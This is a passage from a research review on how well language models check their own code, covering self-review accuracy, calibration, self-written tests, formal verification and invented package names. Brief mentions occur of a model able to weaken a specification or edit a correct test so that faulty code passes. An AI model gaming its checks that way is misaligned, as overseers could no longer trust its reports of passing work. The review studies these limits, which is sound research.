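The test reports barely helped with ordinary bugs, and about 75% of their explanations for wrong functions and failed repairs were inaccurate. In one report on a correct function that sums the cubes of even numbers, GPT-3.5 gave the expected output as 216, then worked out the right answer, 288, in brackets beside it, but still concluded that the function had failed. The reports were better for vulnerabilities. They identified 11 of 13 and explained all 11 correctly, but also flagged 23 of the 35 safe programs.

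Yu and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with GPT-4. The table gives the counts for the Python functions in HumanEval and the balanced accuracy calculated from them.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5: wrong caught | GPT-3.5: right rejected | GPT-3.5: balanced accuracy | GPT-4: wrong caught | GPT-4: right rejected | GPT-4: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 6 of 48 | 0 of 116 | 56% | 9 of 36 | 5 of 128 | 61% |
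| Guiding question | 20 of 48 | 31 of 116 | 57% | 23 of 36 | 19 of 128 | 75% |
| Test report | 3 of 48 | 3 of 116 | 52% | 3 of 36 | 2 of 128 | 53% |

For GPT-3.5, the guiding question mostly replaced missed bugs with false alarms. GPT-4 distinguished correct code from incorrect code considerably better with the guiding question, and 20 of its 23 explanations were correct. Yu and colleagues write that GPT-4 left their overall conclusion unchanged, which is fair for the direct question but understates this improvement. The gain was smaller elsewhere. On repairs, GPT-4 with the guiding question caught 19 of 28 failed repairs but also rejected 55 of 136 successful ones.

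### Rejecting code that is correct

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite error: models rejected correct programs. They gave five models pairs of programs from three public benchmarks, one correct and one buggy, and asked whether each program met its requirement. The models had not written these programs, so this was not strictly a self-check. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a fix as well. The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected on two of the benchmarks.

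| Model | HumanEval: verdict | HumanEval: with explanation | HumanEval: with explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict | MBPP: with explanation | MBPP: with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
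| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, but asking for an explanation and a fix made every model reject correct code more often on every benchmark. The prompts told the models to give the verdict first, so the explanation could hardly have influenced it. The instruction itself changed the verdict, and it may have done so in the same way as Yu and colleagues' guiding question, by suggesting that there was a problem to find.

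Jin and Chen sorted the models' 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. In 48% of them, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would trigger it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the task never stated, 13% on a supposed boundary error and 12% on a misreading of the task. When models rightly rejected buggy programs, they identified the symptom more reliably than the cause. Under the longest prompt, their explanations matched the labelled symptom at least 91% of the time, but the type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time.

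These rates are too high for current models, and some of the rejected programs really were wrong. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and audited the benchmarks. The released tests for MBPP defined their checks but never ran them, so every function that loaded passed. The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 different tasks, so one bad label could count against a model several times. Stronger tests exposed faults in 25 supposedly correct programs from HumanEval and MBPP, and Farrag later found many more by following up the models' objections.

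With the original labels and scoring, the newer models rejected 14.9% of programs labelled correct when asked only for a verdict, and 20.3% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Jin and Chen's models averaged 41.9% and 60.7%. Because the labels and scoring were the same, bad labels can't explain this difference. Better models probably account for most of it. On the audited programs, which also included Java versions, the newer models' rates were 10.6% and 16.0%. These fell to 3.7% and 5.9% after Farrag corrected the labels further. The last two rates may be slightly too low, because the search for hidden faults concentrated on programs that the models had rejected.

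The newer models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs under either prompt. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected one of them with the sort of tracing that `search_insert` would need. It followed a faulty greatest-common-divisor function from gcd(35, 21) to gcd(14, 21) and pointed out that the function would then call itself with the same arguments forever. It also proposed a fix that passed the tests.

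Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on what the developer gets in return. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are buggy. At the corrected rates, asking only for a verdict flags nearly all 10 buggy programs and about 3 correct ones. Also asking for an explanation and a fix raises the false alarms to about 5, but produces 9 fixes that pass the tests. The fixes are riskier when the original program was correct. Of the changes models proposed to programs with no known fault, 29% failed the tests or would not run.

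Results also vary a lot by model and language. When asked for a simple verdict, GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8% of the audited correct programs, while GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9%. Farrag also cites RTLReview-Bench, a 2026 test on hardware designs in which twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs.

Models that are good at finding planted bugs in short, well-known exercises are not necessarily as good at finding their own mistakes. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of only 57% to 74% for models judging programs they had written.

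### Checking code against stated rules

Developers often add rules about how a program should be built, such as "use no outside libraries". Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, gave models tasks with six such rules each. Anthropic's Opus then audited the finished code. Tang reports that Opus overstated compliance, rating it at 0.963 when an automatic scorer measured 0.950. Where the two disagreed, Opus was more lenient in 29 cases and stricter in 11.

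That gap is small and may not be real. The 0.950 figure matches an early count of 73 violations in 1,482 checks. Tang later found that the scorer had recorded 26 of them wrongly, for instance by counting a forbidden word in a comment. With the remaining 47 violations, compliance is 0.968, slightly above the rating Opus gave. Tang also discarded a much larger apparent gap for a DeepSeek model after finding that a platform fault had produced identical files for different tasks.

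Models followed 99.8% of ordinary rules but only 90.5% of rules that forbade their usual way of doing something. In one follow-up task, Opus was told not to use Python's `urllib` library. It wrote the network code without it but used the library's address parser in all nine runs. A text search for `urllib` would catch this without a model's judgement.

### What token probabilities add

A developer deciding how carefully to review a piece of code ideally needs a probability that the code is right, not just a verdict. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and two older code models, Codex and CodeGen2, could provide such a probability. The researchers tried four measures of confidence: the mean of the token probabilities, their product, P(True) and confidence stated in words.

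None of the confidence measures was reliable as it stood. Among single-line completions with a mean token probability above 90%, only 52% passed the tests. Roughly 30% of all completions passed, so the mean is somewhat informative but badly overconfident. Across tasks, the expected calibration error of the mean and product of the token probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.73.

A made-up example shows why both scores work poorly on code. Suppose a function has 80 tokens, each with probability 0.99. The mean is 0.99 and the product is 0.45. If one token, such as the one after `high = mid`, instead has probability 0.4, the mean falls only to 0.983, even though that token could break the function. The product falls to 0.18, but it would also fall if the function were longer.

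*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) therefore proposes using the lowest token probability, or the average of the few lowest. This would expose the doubtful token here. But a model can also give a low probability to a harmless choice, such as a variable name, and it may have given `high = mid` a high probability.

Spiess and colleagues judged each signal by its Brier score, B, which is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. They compared this with a forecaster who gives every program the same probability, namely the overall success rate r:

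$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{r(1-r)}$$

Here p_i is the confidence in program i, and y_i is 1 if the program is right and 0 if it is wrong. A skill of 1 is perfect, and a negative skill means the confidence signal predicted worse than the constant forecast. GPT-3.5 solved 72% of the problems in MBPP, so a constant forecast of 0.72 has a Brier score of about 0.20. Using the product of the model's token probabilities as the confidence gave a Brier score of 0.71, a skill of about −2.5, because the product is close to zero for almost any complete function.

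Rescaling can correct this kind of error. In Platt scaling, the developer fits two numbers, a and b, to programs whose outcomes are known, and replaces each confidence p with

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\ln p + b)}}$$

After rescaling, the product reached a skill of 0.15 for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, and P(True) reached 0.14. The German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. On single-line completions, however, asking the model about its code with P(True) had no skill for any of the three models, while the mean and product of the probabilities it had already computed reached 0.07 to 0.09. Adding similar examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's P(True) skill on completions from 0 to 0.15.

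Rescaling can make a useless signal look calibrated by moving every confidence to the overall success rate, so Spiess and colleagues report skill as well as calibration error. It also needs labelled outcomes from similar work. When the researchers fitted its two numbers on line completions and applied them to whole functions, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28.

In later research, *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) uses probes to estimate which parts of a program need repair. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) extends the question from whether the code works to whether it is secure.

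### What the model's internal structure adds

He and colleagues looked for signs of error in how Gemma-2-2B computed each line. They approximated parts of the network with transcoders, components that reproduce a layer's output using a small number of active features. They then drew an attribution graph, which links features, input tokens and the predicted output according to how strongly each contributes to the next. They represented whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce as separate error nodes in the graph.

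The method turns each graph into a list of measurements, such as the number of active features and how densely they connect. One measurement is the influence of the error nodes relative to that of the features:

$$\eta = \frac{\sum_{u \in \text{errors}}\sum_{v}|w_{uv}|}{\sum_{u \in \text{features}}\sum_{v}|w_{uv}|}$$

where w_uv is the strength of the link from node u to node v. A high η means that much of the computation is unexplained. A classifier built from decision trees then predicts from all the measurements whether the line is correct.

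The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++, while the other methods tested, mostly based on token probabilities, ranged from 0.43 to 0.59. This is evidence that the model's internal computation contains information about errors that token probabilities don't contain. It doesn't show that the graphs are necessary, because none of the other methods was an ordinary probe trained on the same labels. The labels may also be unreliable, since they came from GPT-4o reading each line and not from tests, so the classifier may partly have learned to predict GPT-4o's opinion.

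The method is still weak as a practical check. To catch 95% of the faulty Python lines, it would have to flag 78% of the correct ones. It also transfers poorly between languages, although He and colleagues describe its generalisation as robust. On Python, a classifier trained on Java scored 0.55 and one trained on C++ scored 0.53, both close to chance.

The method flagged the faulty line in `search_insert`. The researchers traced the error to one feature, which they interpreted as a "greedy matching" habit, and switched it off. The model then wrote `high = mid - 1`. This suggests the feature helped cause the bug, but it is a single case, and the researchers knew the right answer when they chose which feature to switch off.

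## How much do tests that the model writes itself add?

Unlike prose, code can be tested by running it. Running the faulty `search_insert` on an input that triggers its infinite loop exposes the bug when a time limit expires, so no model has to trace the loop by reading the code.

Running a program shows only what it does. Checking whether that is right requires a test, which pairs an input with an expected output. If the user supplies no tests, the model has to write them. It may choose inputs that never trigger the bug, or get an expected output wrong, so that a correct program fails.

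### Choosing among many programs

One way to limit the damage from bad tests is to write a great many and look for agreement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had a model write 100 programs for each task and, separately, up to 500 tests. They ran every program on every test and put programs that passed exactly the same tests into one group. Each group S then received a score:

$$f(S) = |S_x|\cdot|S_y|$$

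Here |S_x| is the number of programs in the group and |S_y| is the number of tests they pass. The method returns any program from the group with the highest score. It assumes that wrong programs fail in different ways, so they should rarely agree by chance.

That assumption fails when a task is easy to misread. One HumanEval task is to write a function that sorts a list in ascending order if "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The quoted phrase means the first value plus the last, but some programs added up every value. In the made-up example below, three programs add up every value and two add only the first and last. The model has also written five tests, and the third test is based on the same misreading.

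| Test input | Expected output | Three programs that add every value | Two correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | [1, 2] | Pass | Pass |
| [3, 1] | [3, 1] | Pass | Pass |
| [4, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 4] | Pass | Fail |
| [2, 3, 4] | [4, 3, 2] | Fail | Pass |
| [1, 5, 2] | [1, 2, 5] | Fail | Pass |

The three wrong programs pass three tests and score 9. The two correct programs pass four tests and score 8, so the method returns a wrong program.

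In their experiments, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the square root of the number of programs, because they considered passing tests better evidence than having many similar programs. This changes the scores to about 5.2 for the wrong group and 5.7 for the correct one. But a fourth program with the misreading would raise the wrong group's score to 6. On the real task, four wrong programs passed 138 tests and three correct ones passed 158, so the wrong group still scored higher, 276 to 274, even with the square root.

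The method still helped a lot on average. With the strongest Codex model of the time, it raised the share of HumanEval tasks solved from 47.0% to 65.8%. Ranking groups by size alone gave 55.9%, and ranking them by tests passed alone gave 58.4%, so both parts of the score contributed. A weaker Codex model solved 33.5% of tasks by writing a single program, but only 29.9% when its programs were ranked by tests alone. On competition-level problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, the method raised the strongest model's result only from 1.8% to 2.2%.

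On 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, the weaker model wrote a correct program that did not reach the top group. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attributed about 80% of these cases to the model misunderstanding the task. On average, the model's tests ran 95% of the statements in the reference solutions, so tests can run nearly all of the code and still lead to the wrong choice.

Researchers still use this method, although Codex itself is obsolete. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) includes it as a baseline and identifies writing the tests as its main overhead, so it cuts the number of test-writing samples from 100 to 20 per problem on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a system that applies the same kind of agreement to the tests themselves and discards those that look invalid.

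### Repairing a program after it fails

A model can also try to fix one program instead of choosing among several. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a program, explains it in words, and receives feedback on whether it is right, either from test results or from its own judgement. It repeats these steps until the feedback is positive or it has made ten attempts.

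One of their worked examples is a database query for customers who have both an "On Road" order and a "Shipped" order. The first query used OR, which returns customers with either kind. After explaining the query and comparing it with the question, the model changed OR to AND. The new query returned an empty table, because no single order has both statuses. The third version found the customers with each status separately and kept those on both lists.

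Most of the benefit came from running tests. When GPT-4 translated functions from C++ to Python, its success rate rose from 77.3% to 90.4% with test results and explanations, but only to 78.4% at best without running anything. On MBPP, it rose from 72.8% to 80.6% with test results and to 76.4% without. Codex got worse on MBPP when its only feedback was its own simple verdict, falling from 61.4% to 57.6%. The tests in these experiments came with the tasks, and the translation prompts contained all ten tests for each function.

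Repair also uses model calls that could go to fresh attempts. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared repair with fresh attempts alone, keeping the total number of programs equal. On APPS, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well with repair when it wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once. It did 0.97 times as well when it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each. Starting with a varied set of programs helped more than repeatedly trying to repair a bad one.

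Better feedback made repair more effective. When GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's errors, GPT-3.5 did better than when it explained them itself or made fresh attempts. Olausson and colleagues also recruited 16 people to explain the faults in 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. On competition-level problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the participants, and none of GPT-4's expressed uncertainty.

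Both of these 2023 studies gave the models trustworthy tests. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared such tests with ten that the model wrote for each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt and after two rounds of repair, in which the model saw the details of each failure. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to the original benchmarks for the final grading.

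| Model | HumanEval+: first attempt | HumanEval+: supplied tests | HumanEval+: own tests | MBPP+: first attempt | MBPP+: supplied tests | MBPP+: own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 | 76.5 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 86.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 | 71.2 | 78.6 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 | 70.6 | 74.3 | 69.0 |

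Every model improved when it was given supplied tests, but none improved with tests it wrote itself, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost ten points on HumanEval+. About 90% of the expected outputs GPT-4o wrote for its HumanEval tests were right, but only 59% of the problems had all their outputs right. If errors were spread evenly over ten tests per problem, that figure would be about 34%, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain problems. This would happen if the model misread some tasks and then got several of their tests wrong.

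Wrong tests do more harm when most programs are already correct. Suppose a model's tests fail 30% of correct programs and 80% of wrong ones. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, 27 of the 35 failures are false alarms, and each could lead the model to break working code. If only 46 are correct, about 14 of the 57 failures are false alarms.

GPT-4o's own tests helped it on LiveCodeBench. It solved 46.0% of the problems at its first attempt, and 49.1% when it was told only that a program had failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 55.8% with this minimal feedback but fell to 49.3% when it was also given details of the failure, presumably because a wrong expected output in a test leads the model to make the wrong repair.

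Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried showing the model how the program's variables changed during a run, without any expected output or result. This avoided most of the losses, but the gains were small. GPT-4o's score rose from 76.5% to 79.1% on MBPP+, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 89.0% to 87.2% on HumanEval+.

A more recent system, *TDD-Agent* (2026), lets the model revise its tests as well as its code after a failure. The model can then fix a wrong test instead of rejecting a correct program, but it can also change a correct test to fit a faulty program.

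### What the tests leave out

A test suite can also be too easy. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's private tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming practice site with its own tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. LiveCodeBench's tests probably lacked the inputs that would have exposed the bugs. Wrong expected outputs are an unlikely explanation, because LiveCodeBench calculates them with a reference solution.

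Tests written entirely by a model are weaker still. Ma and colleagues collected 1,840 competition problems, with an average of 37 wrong human submissions each, and had three open models write 50 tests per problem. Many of the tests did not match the reference solution. The test suites often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong submissions, and caught all of them on fewer than 10% of the problems.

People wrote the faulty programs behind these figures, so the figures do not directly measure how well a model checks its own code. Ma and colleagues found that models' errors resemble each other while human errors vary widely, so tests that miss human bugs might still catch a model's own. However, on problems from the contest site AtCoder, model-written solutions passed model-written tests much more easily than the official ones, which suggests that model-written tests may miss models' errors too.

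Adding more tests of the same kind helps less and less. If one test has an average probability p of exposing a bug, and the tests' successes have an average correlation ρ, then n tests are worth only about n_eff independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} \qquad\qquad \text{detection rate} \approx 1-(1-p)^{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

For example, if p is 0.1 and ρ is 0.05, ten tests catch the bug about 52% of the time, 100 tests 83% and 1,000 tests 87%. The limit is 88%, however many tests the model writes. If the tests were independent, 100 would almost certainly catch the bug. In experiments with randomly chosen inputs, the detection rate levelled off in the same way.

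Ma and colleagues got better results by giving a model both correct and faulty human solutions to study before it wrote tests. The resulting test suites caught 90.6% of wrong submissions, and on 32.6% of problems they caught every known wrong submission. A model working on a new task usually has no such solutions to study.

Expert reviewers have found that model-written tests can miss cases and reject correct programs. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) asked programmers to review model-written tests for 300 Python samples. The programmers judged 21% of the tests correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the programs that failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.07 between the model's tests and the experts'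 tests, but 0.77 between the junior and senior experts. The model wrote these tests from a basic prompt, and more elaborate prompts might have produced better tests.

These faults also affect training, because developers often train models on programs that pass model-written tests. Gureja and colleagues call the resulting limit a "verification ceiling". Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one improved the trained model by 3 points, but requiring more than two made it worse, partly because the stricter filter removed many of the harder problems. Having another model read the programs and choose among them worked about as well as filtering with the group's improved tests. Other work, such as ReVeal, tries to improve the tests by training a model to write and run its own.

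### Proving a program against the model's own specification

Unlike tests, formal verification can cover every allowed input. A specification states in logic which inputs the program must accept and what must be true of its output, and a verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies it. The proof is an external check, but the model may have written the specification. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a mainly conceptual paper, argues that the specification limits such checks, because even a rigorous verifier cannot establish that it matches what the user wanted.

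In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how often this goes wrong. Their benchmark, VeriCodeBench, has 100 tasks in each of four programming languages. The model turns a plain-language request into a specification, then writes code to satisfy it, and a verifier checks the code against that specification. A separate automatic check compares the specification with a hidden list of requirements. A task counts as a joint success only if the verifier accepts the code and the specification covers the whole list.

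The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 5 without any repair. The last column gives the number of programs proved when the researchers supplied the specification.

| Language | Average share of requirements covered | Programs proved, own specification | Joint successes | Programs proved, supplied specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 69% | 73 | 30 | 87 |
| Java | 91% | 90 | 65 | 96 |
| Rust | 81% | 96 | 68 | 98 |
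| Python | 94% | 79 | 76 | 95 |

Claude Sonnet 5 produced a proved program for about 85% of the tasks, but only 60% of the tasks had both a proof and a specification that covered all the requirements. Across all four models in the study, the figures were 71% and 44%, so nearly four in ten proofs relied on an incomplete specification.

One Python task shows how this can happen. The function should return x if a flag is true and y otherwise, but the model's specification covered only the first case:

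```python
Ensures(Implies(flag, Result() == x))
```

A function that always returned x would satisfy this line, and the verifier would correctly accept it. A specification can also make a proof too easy by excluding difficult inputs. If it requires a non-empty list, for example, the proof doesn't cover empty lists. On two Rust tasks, the model's specifications didn't require a multiplication to be safe, and the verifier accepted the code. When the researchers supplied specifications with this requirement, the model's programs failed because the result might be too large to store.

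The automatic check may be slightly too strict. One Rust specification used a single equation to describe removing the last item from a list. The check counted only two of the three requirements as met, although an equation of this kind would seem to imply all three. Some joint failures may therefore come from how the model phrased a specification, not from missing requirements.

Repairing the code does little to fix a bad specification. When the models could revise their programs using the verifier's error messages, the share of tasks with a proved program rose from 71% to 80%, but joint success rose only from 44% to 47%. Qian and colleagues kept each specification fixed during repair because a model could otherwise make the proof easier by deleting a requirement.

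Qian and colleagues also tried to improve the specifications by having the model list each requirement separately, translate the list into logic and review the result. Average coverage rose from 72% to 78%, but the share of programs proved at the first attempt fell from 71% to 66%, because fuller specifications are often harder to satisfy. With repair added, joint success reached 49% on average and 65.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the researchers supplied the specifications themselves, Claude Sonnet 5 with repair proved 91 of the 100 C programs and all 300 programs in the other languages.

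## Can a model recognise software packages that it has invented?

Programmers install shared code, in units called packages, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package hallucination occurs when a model invents a package that does not exist. In an example from *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), a model asked for Python code to store passwords safely imports `securehashlib`, a plausible name but not a real package. A registry lookup exposes the error without a test suite or a human grader. The error is a security risk because an attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code, which then runs on the computer of anyone who installs it.

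Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Commercial models (all versions of GPT) invented at least 5.2% of the package names they gave, and open models at least 21.7%. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports rates of 3.6% to 5.0% for five frontier models from 2026, and open models were no longer worse than the others.

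### Asking whether a name exists

Many invented names recur when the same prompt is run again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. A consistency check could therefore catch many of the one-off names, but it would make the recurring ones look reliable.

They also asked four models "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" about a random selection of real and invented names. Some names came from the output of the model being asked, and some from other models.

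| Model | Own names: precision | Own names: recall | Others' names: precision | Others' names: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Three of the four models correctly classified more than 75% of the package names they had generated as real or invented. CodeLlama scored 60% because it called most names valid, including invented ones. These figures are probably averages over real and invented names, since a model that called most names valid could hardly have caught 60% of the invented ones.

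The models did about as well on names they had written as on names written by other models. Kadavath and colleagues found that models have more trouble judging their own answers, but here the question contains only the name, without the request or code that led to it. That may make it easier for a model to reject a name it wrote earlier.

### Why spotting a name does not remove it

Spracklen and colleagues then built this question into a self-refinement loop. The model judged each package it had named, and if it called one invalid, it wrote a new response without that package, up to five times. DeepSeek's rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 13.0%, and CodeLlama's from 26.3% to 25.5%. CodeLlama's bias explains its small improvement, but DeepSeek's is harder to explain because it had seemed to judge packages well.

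A simple model of the loop shows how this can happen. Suppose a share h of the names is invented. The check catches a share c of the invented names and wrongly rejects a share f of the real ones. The model replaces every rejected name with a new one, which has probability r of being invented. After one round, the invented share is

$$h' = h(1-c) + r\,\big[\,hc + (1-h)f\,\big]$$

About 16% of the package names DeepSeek suggests are invented (h). If it made mistakes equally often on invented and real names, its check would reject about 78% of the invented names (c) and 22% of the real ones (f). Out of 100 names, that is about 12 invented ones and 18 real ones. If the replacements were as reliable as the first choices, the invented share would fall to about 8%. If 40% of the replacements were invented, the share would stay at 16%.

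Replacements may well be less reliable, since the model can no longer use its first choice but still has to supply a name. In Li and Gao (2025), *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, GPT-4o-mini invented 8.4% of its Python packages when answering ordinary coding questions, but 37.1% when the prompt explicitly asked it to recommend a package. The recurring names could be another part of the explanation, because a model that invents the same name every time may also call it valid every time. The check would then mostly catch names that the model would not have produced on another attempt.

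### Keeping only confirmed names

Li and Gao tested a procedure that avoids replacements. GPT-4o-mini first lists the packages in its code. For each one, it then answers a separate yes-or-no question about whether that exact name exists in the registry, much as some fact-checking methods check claims one at a time. Finally, it rewrites the code under an instruction to use only the names it has confirmed.

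Before the check, 146 of 1,925 package names were invented, or about 7.6% (the paper prints 7.48%). Afterwards, 57 of 1,569 were invented, or 3.6%. The number of invented names fell by 61% and the number of real ones by 15%. Telling the model not to recommend packages that can't be found worked less well, leaving 90 invented names among 1,398, or 6.4%.

Asking GPT-4o-mini whether a package exists is still an unaided self-check, because the model answers from memory without checking the package registry. The 57 remaining names are ones it either wrongly confirmed or added while rewriting the code.

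### Results for eight small models

Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison of defences in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked eight open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to list useful packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four languages. The table shows the percentage of package names that were invented under ordinary sampling and with up to five rounds of self-refinement.

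| Model | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.3B | 35.6 → 36.2 | 30.0 → 20.0 | 40.8 → 50.9 | 49.1 → 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 12.6 → 26.4 | 10.2 → 15.6 | 24.4 → 29.2 | 44.8 → 39.2 |
| Gemma-1B | 24.1 → 18.4 | 33.7 → 32.0 | 53.9 → 30.0 | 39.9 → 36.7 |
| Gemma-4B | 12.1 → 10.8 | 14.6 → 14.4 | 28.2 → 23.6 | 18.5 → 18.6 |
| Llama-8B | 24.5 → 10.8 | 24.5 → 9.9 | 35.5 → 17.6 | 37.8 → 27.3 |
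| Mistral-7B | 12.4 → 10.3 | 7.6 → 9.4 | 24.9 → 25.4 | 18.6 → 20.0 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 35.1 → 16.9 | 40.4 → 22.6 | 49.0 → 46.5 | 63.1 → 48.2 |
| Qwen-3B | 21.2 → 22.3 | 26.2 → 20.9 | 24.2 → 32.1 | 33.7 → 36.8 |

Self-refinement lowered the hallucination rate in 20 of the 32 cases and raised it in 12. On average, the rate fell from 29.7% to 25.6%. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, also reached 25.6% and needs no extra calls to the model. That tie is a little uncertain because the greedy figures for DeepSeek-6.7B and Llama-8B are identical to the ordinary ones in all four languages, which is unlikely if ordinary decoding samples at random.

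Retrieval did better, with an average rate of 18.1%. Before the model answers, a program searches the registry for the five packages whose descriptions best fit the task and adds them to the prompt. This cut the average rate from 22.2% to 11.5% for Python and from 38.2% to 13.3% for Rust. For JavaScript it raised the rate from 23.4% to 36.1%, and Djire and colleagues suspect that a problem with their npm index or search settings caused the increase.

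Self-refinement looked better when Djire and colleagues named nonexistent packages in the prompt and told the models to install them. Ordinary sampling then produced invented names at rates of 47% to 93%. Self-refinement gave the lowest rate of any method in 13 of the 32 cases. For Gemma-4B on JavaScript, it reduced the rate from 88.6% to 31.0%. But when the models wrote complete programs instead of lists, self-refinement increased the number of both invented and real packages.

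The study also corrects a counting error in earlier work. Python comes with a standard library of modules such as `os`, `math` and `json`, which PyPI doesn't list because nobody needs to install them. A program that checks names only against PyPI counts these modules as invented. For Python, this error would have raised the overall rate from 24.7% to 32.3% under ordinary sampling and from 19.0% to 28.4% with self-refinement. It would also have made self-refinement look less useful, by shrinking the gain from 5.7 points to 3.9.

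Imports cause a similar problem, since a module and its package can have different names. The revised version of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* dropped 26 names from its list of shared inventions because they were correct imports of this kind. Published rates also use different units. Krishna and colleagues count the share of prompts with at least one invented package, and they treat a real package as invented if it appeared after the model's training data ended.

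These small models are not representative of frontier models, which invent package names far less often. Even for small models, the effect of self-refinement depends heavily on the set-up. Two other studies tested self-refinement on some of the same models. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that made a model invent packages in more than half of its attempts. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from an automated tester that searches for prompts likely to make models invent packages. All the figures below are percentages of invented Python packages.

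| Study | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | 16.1 → 13.0 | Not tested |
| Djire and colleagues | 12.6 → 26.4 | 24.5 → 10.8 |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | 40.9 → 22.6 | 43.1 → 39.0 |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 8.4 → 7.6 | 5.7 → 4.2 |

Djire and colleagues found that self-refinement more than halved Llama's rate of invented packages but more than doubled DeepSeek's. On the hard prompts, DeepSeek benefited much more than Llama, though Liu, Zhao and colleagues do not make clear whether the model or PyPI did the checking there. A single result for one model is therefore weak evidence of whether that model can recognise packages it has invented.

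### Real names in the wrong place

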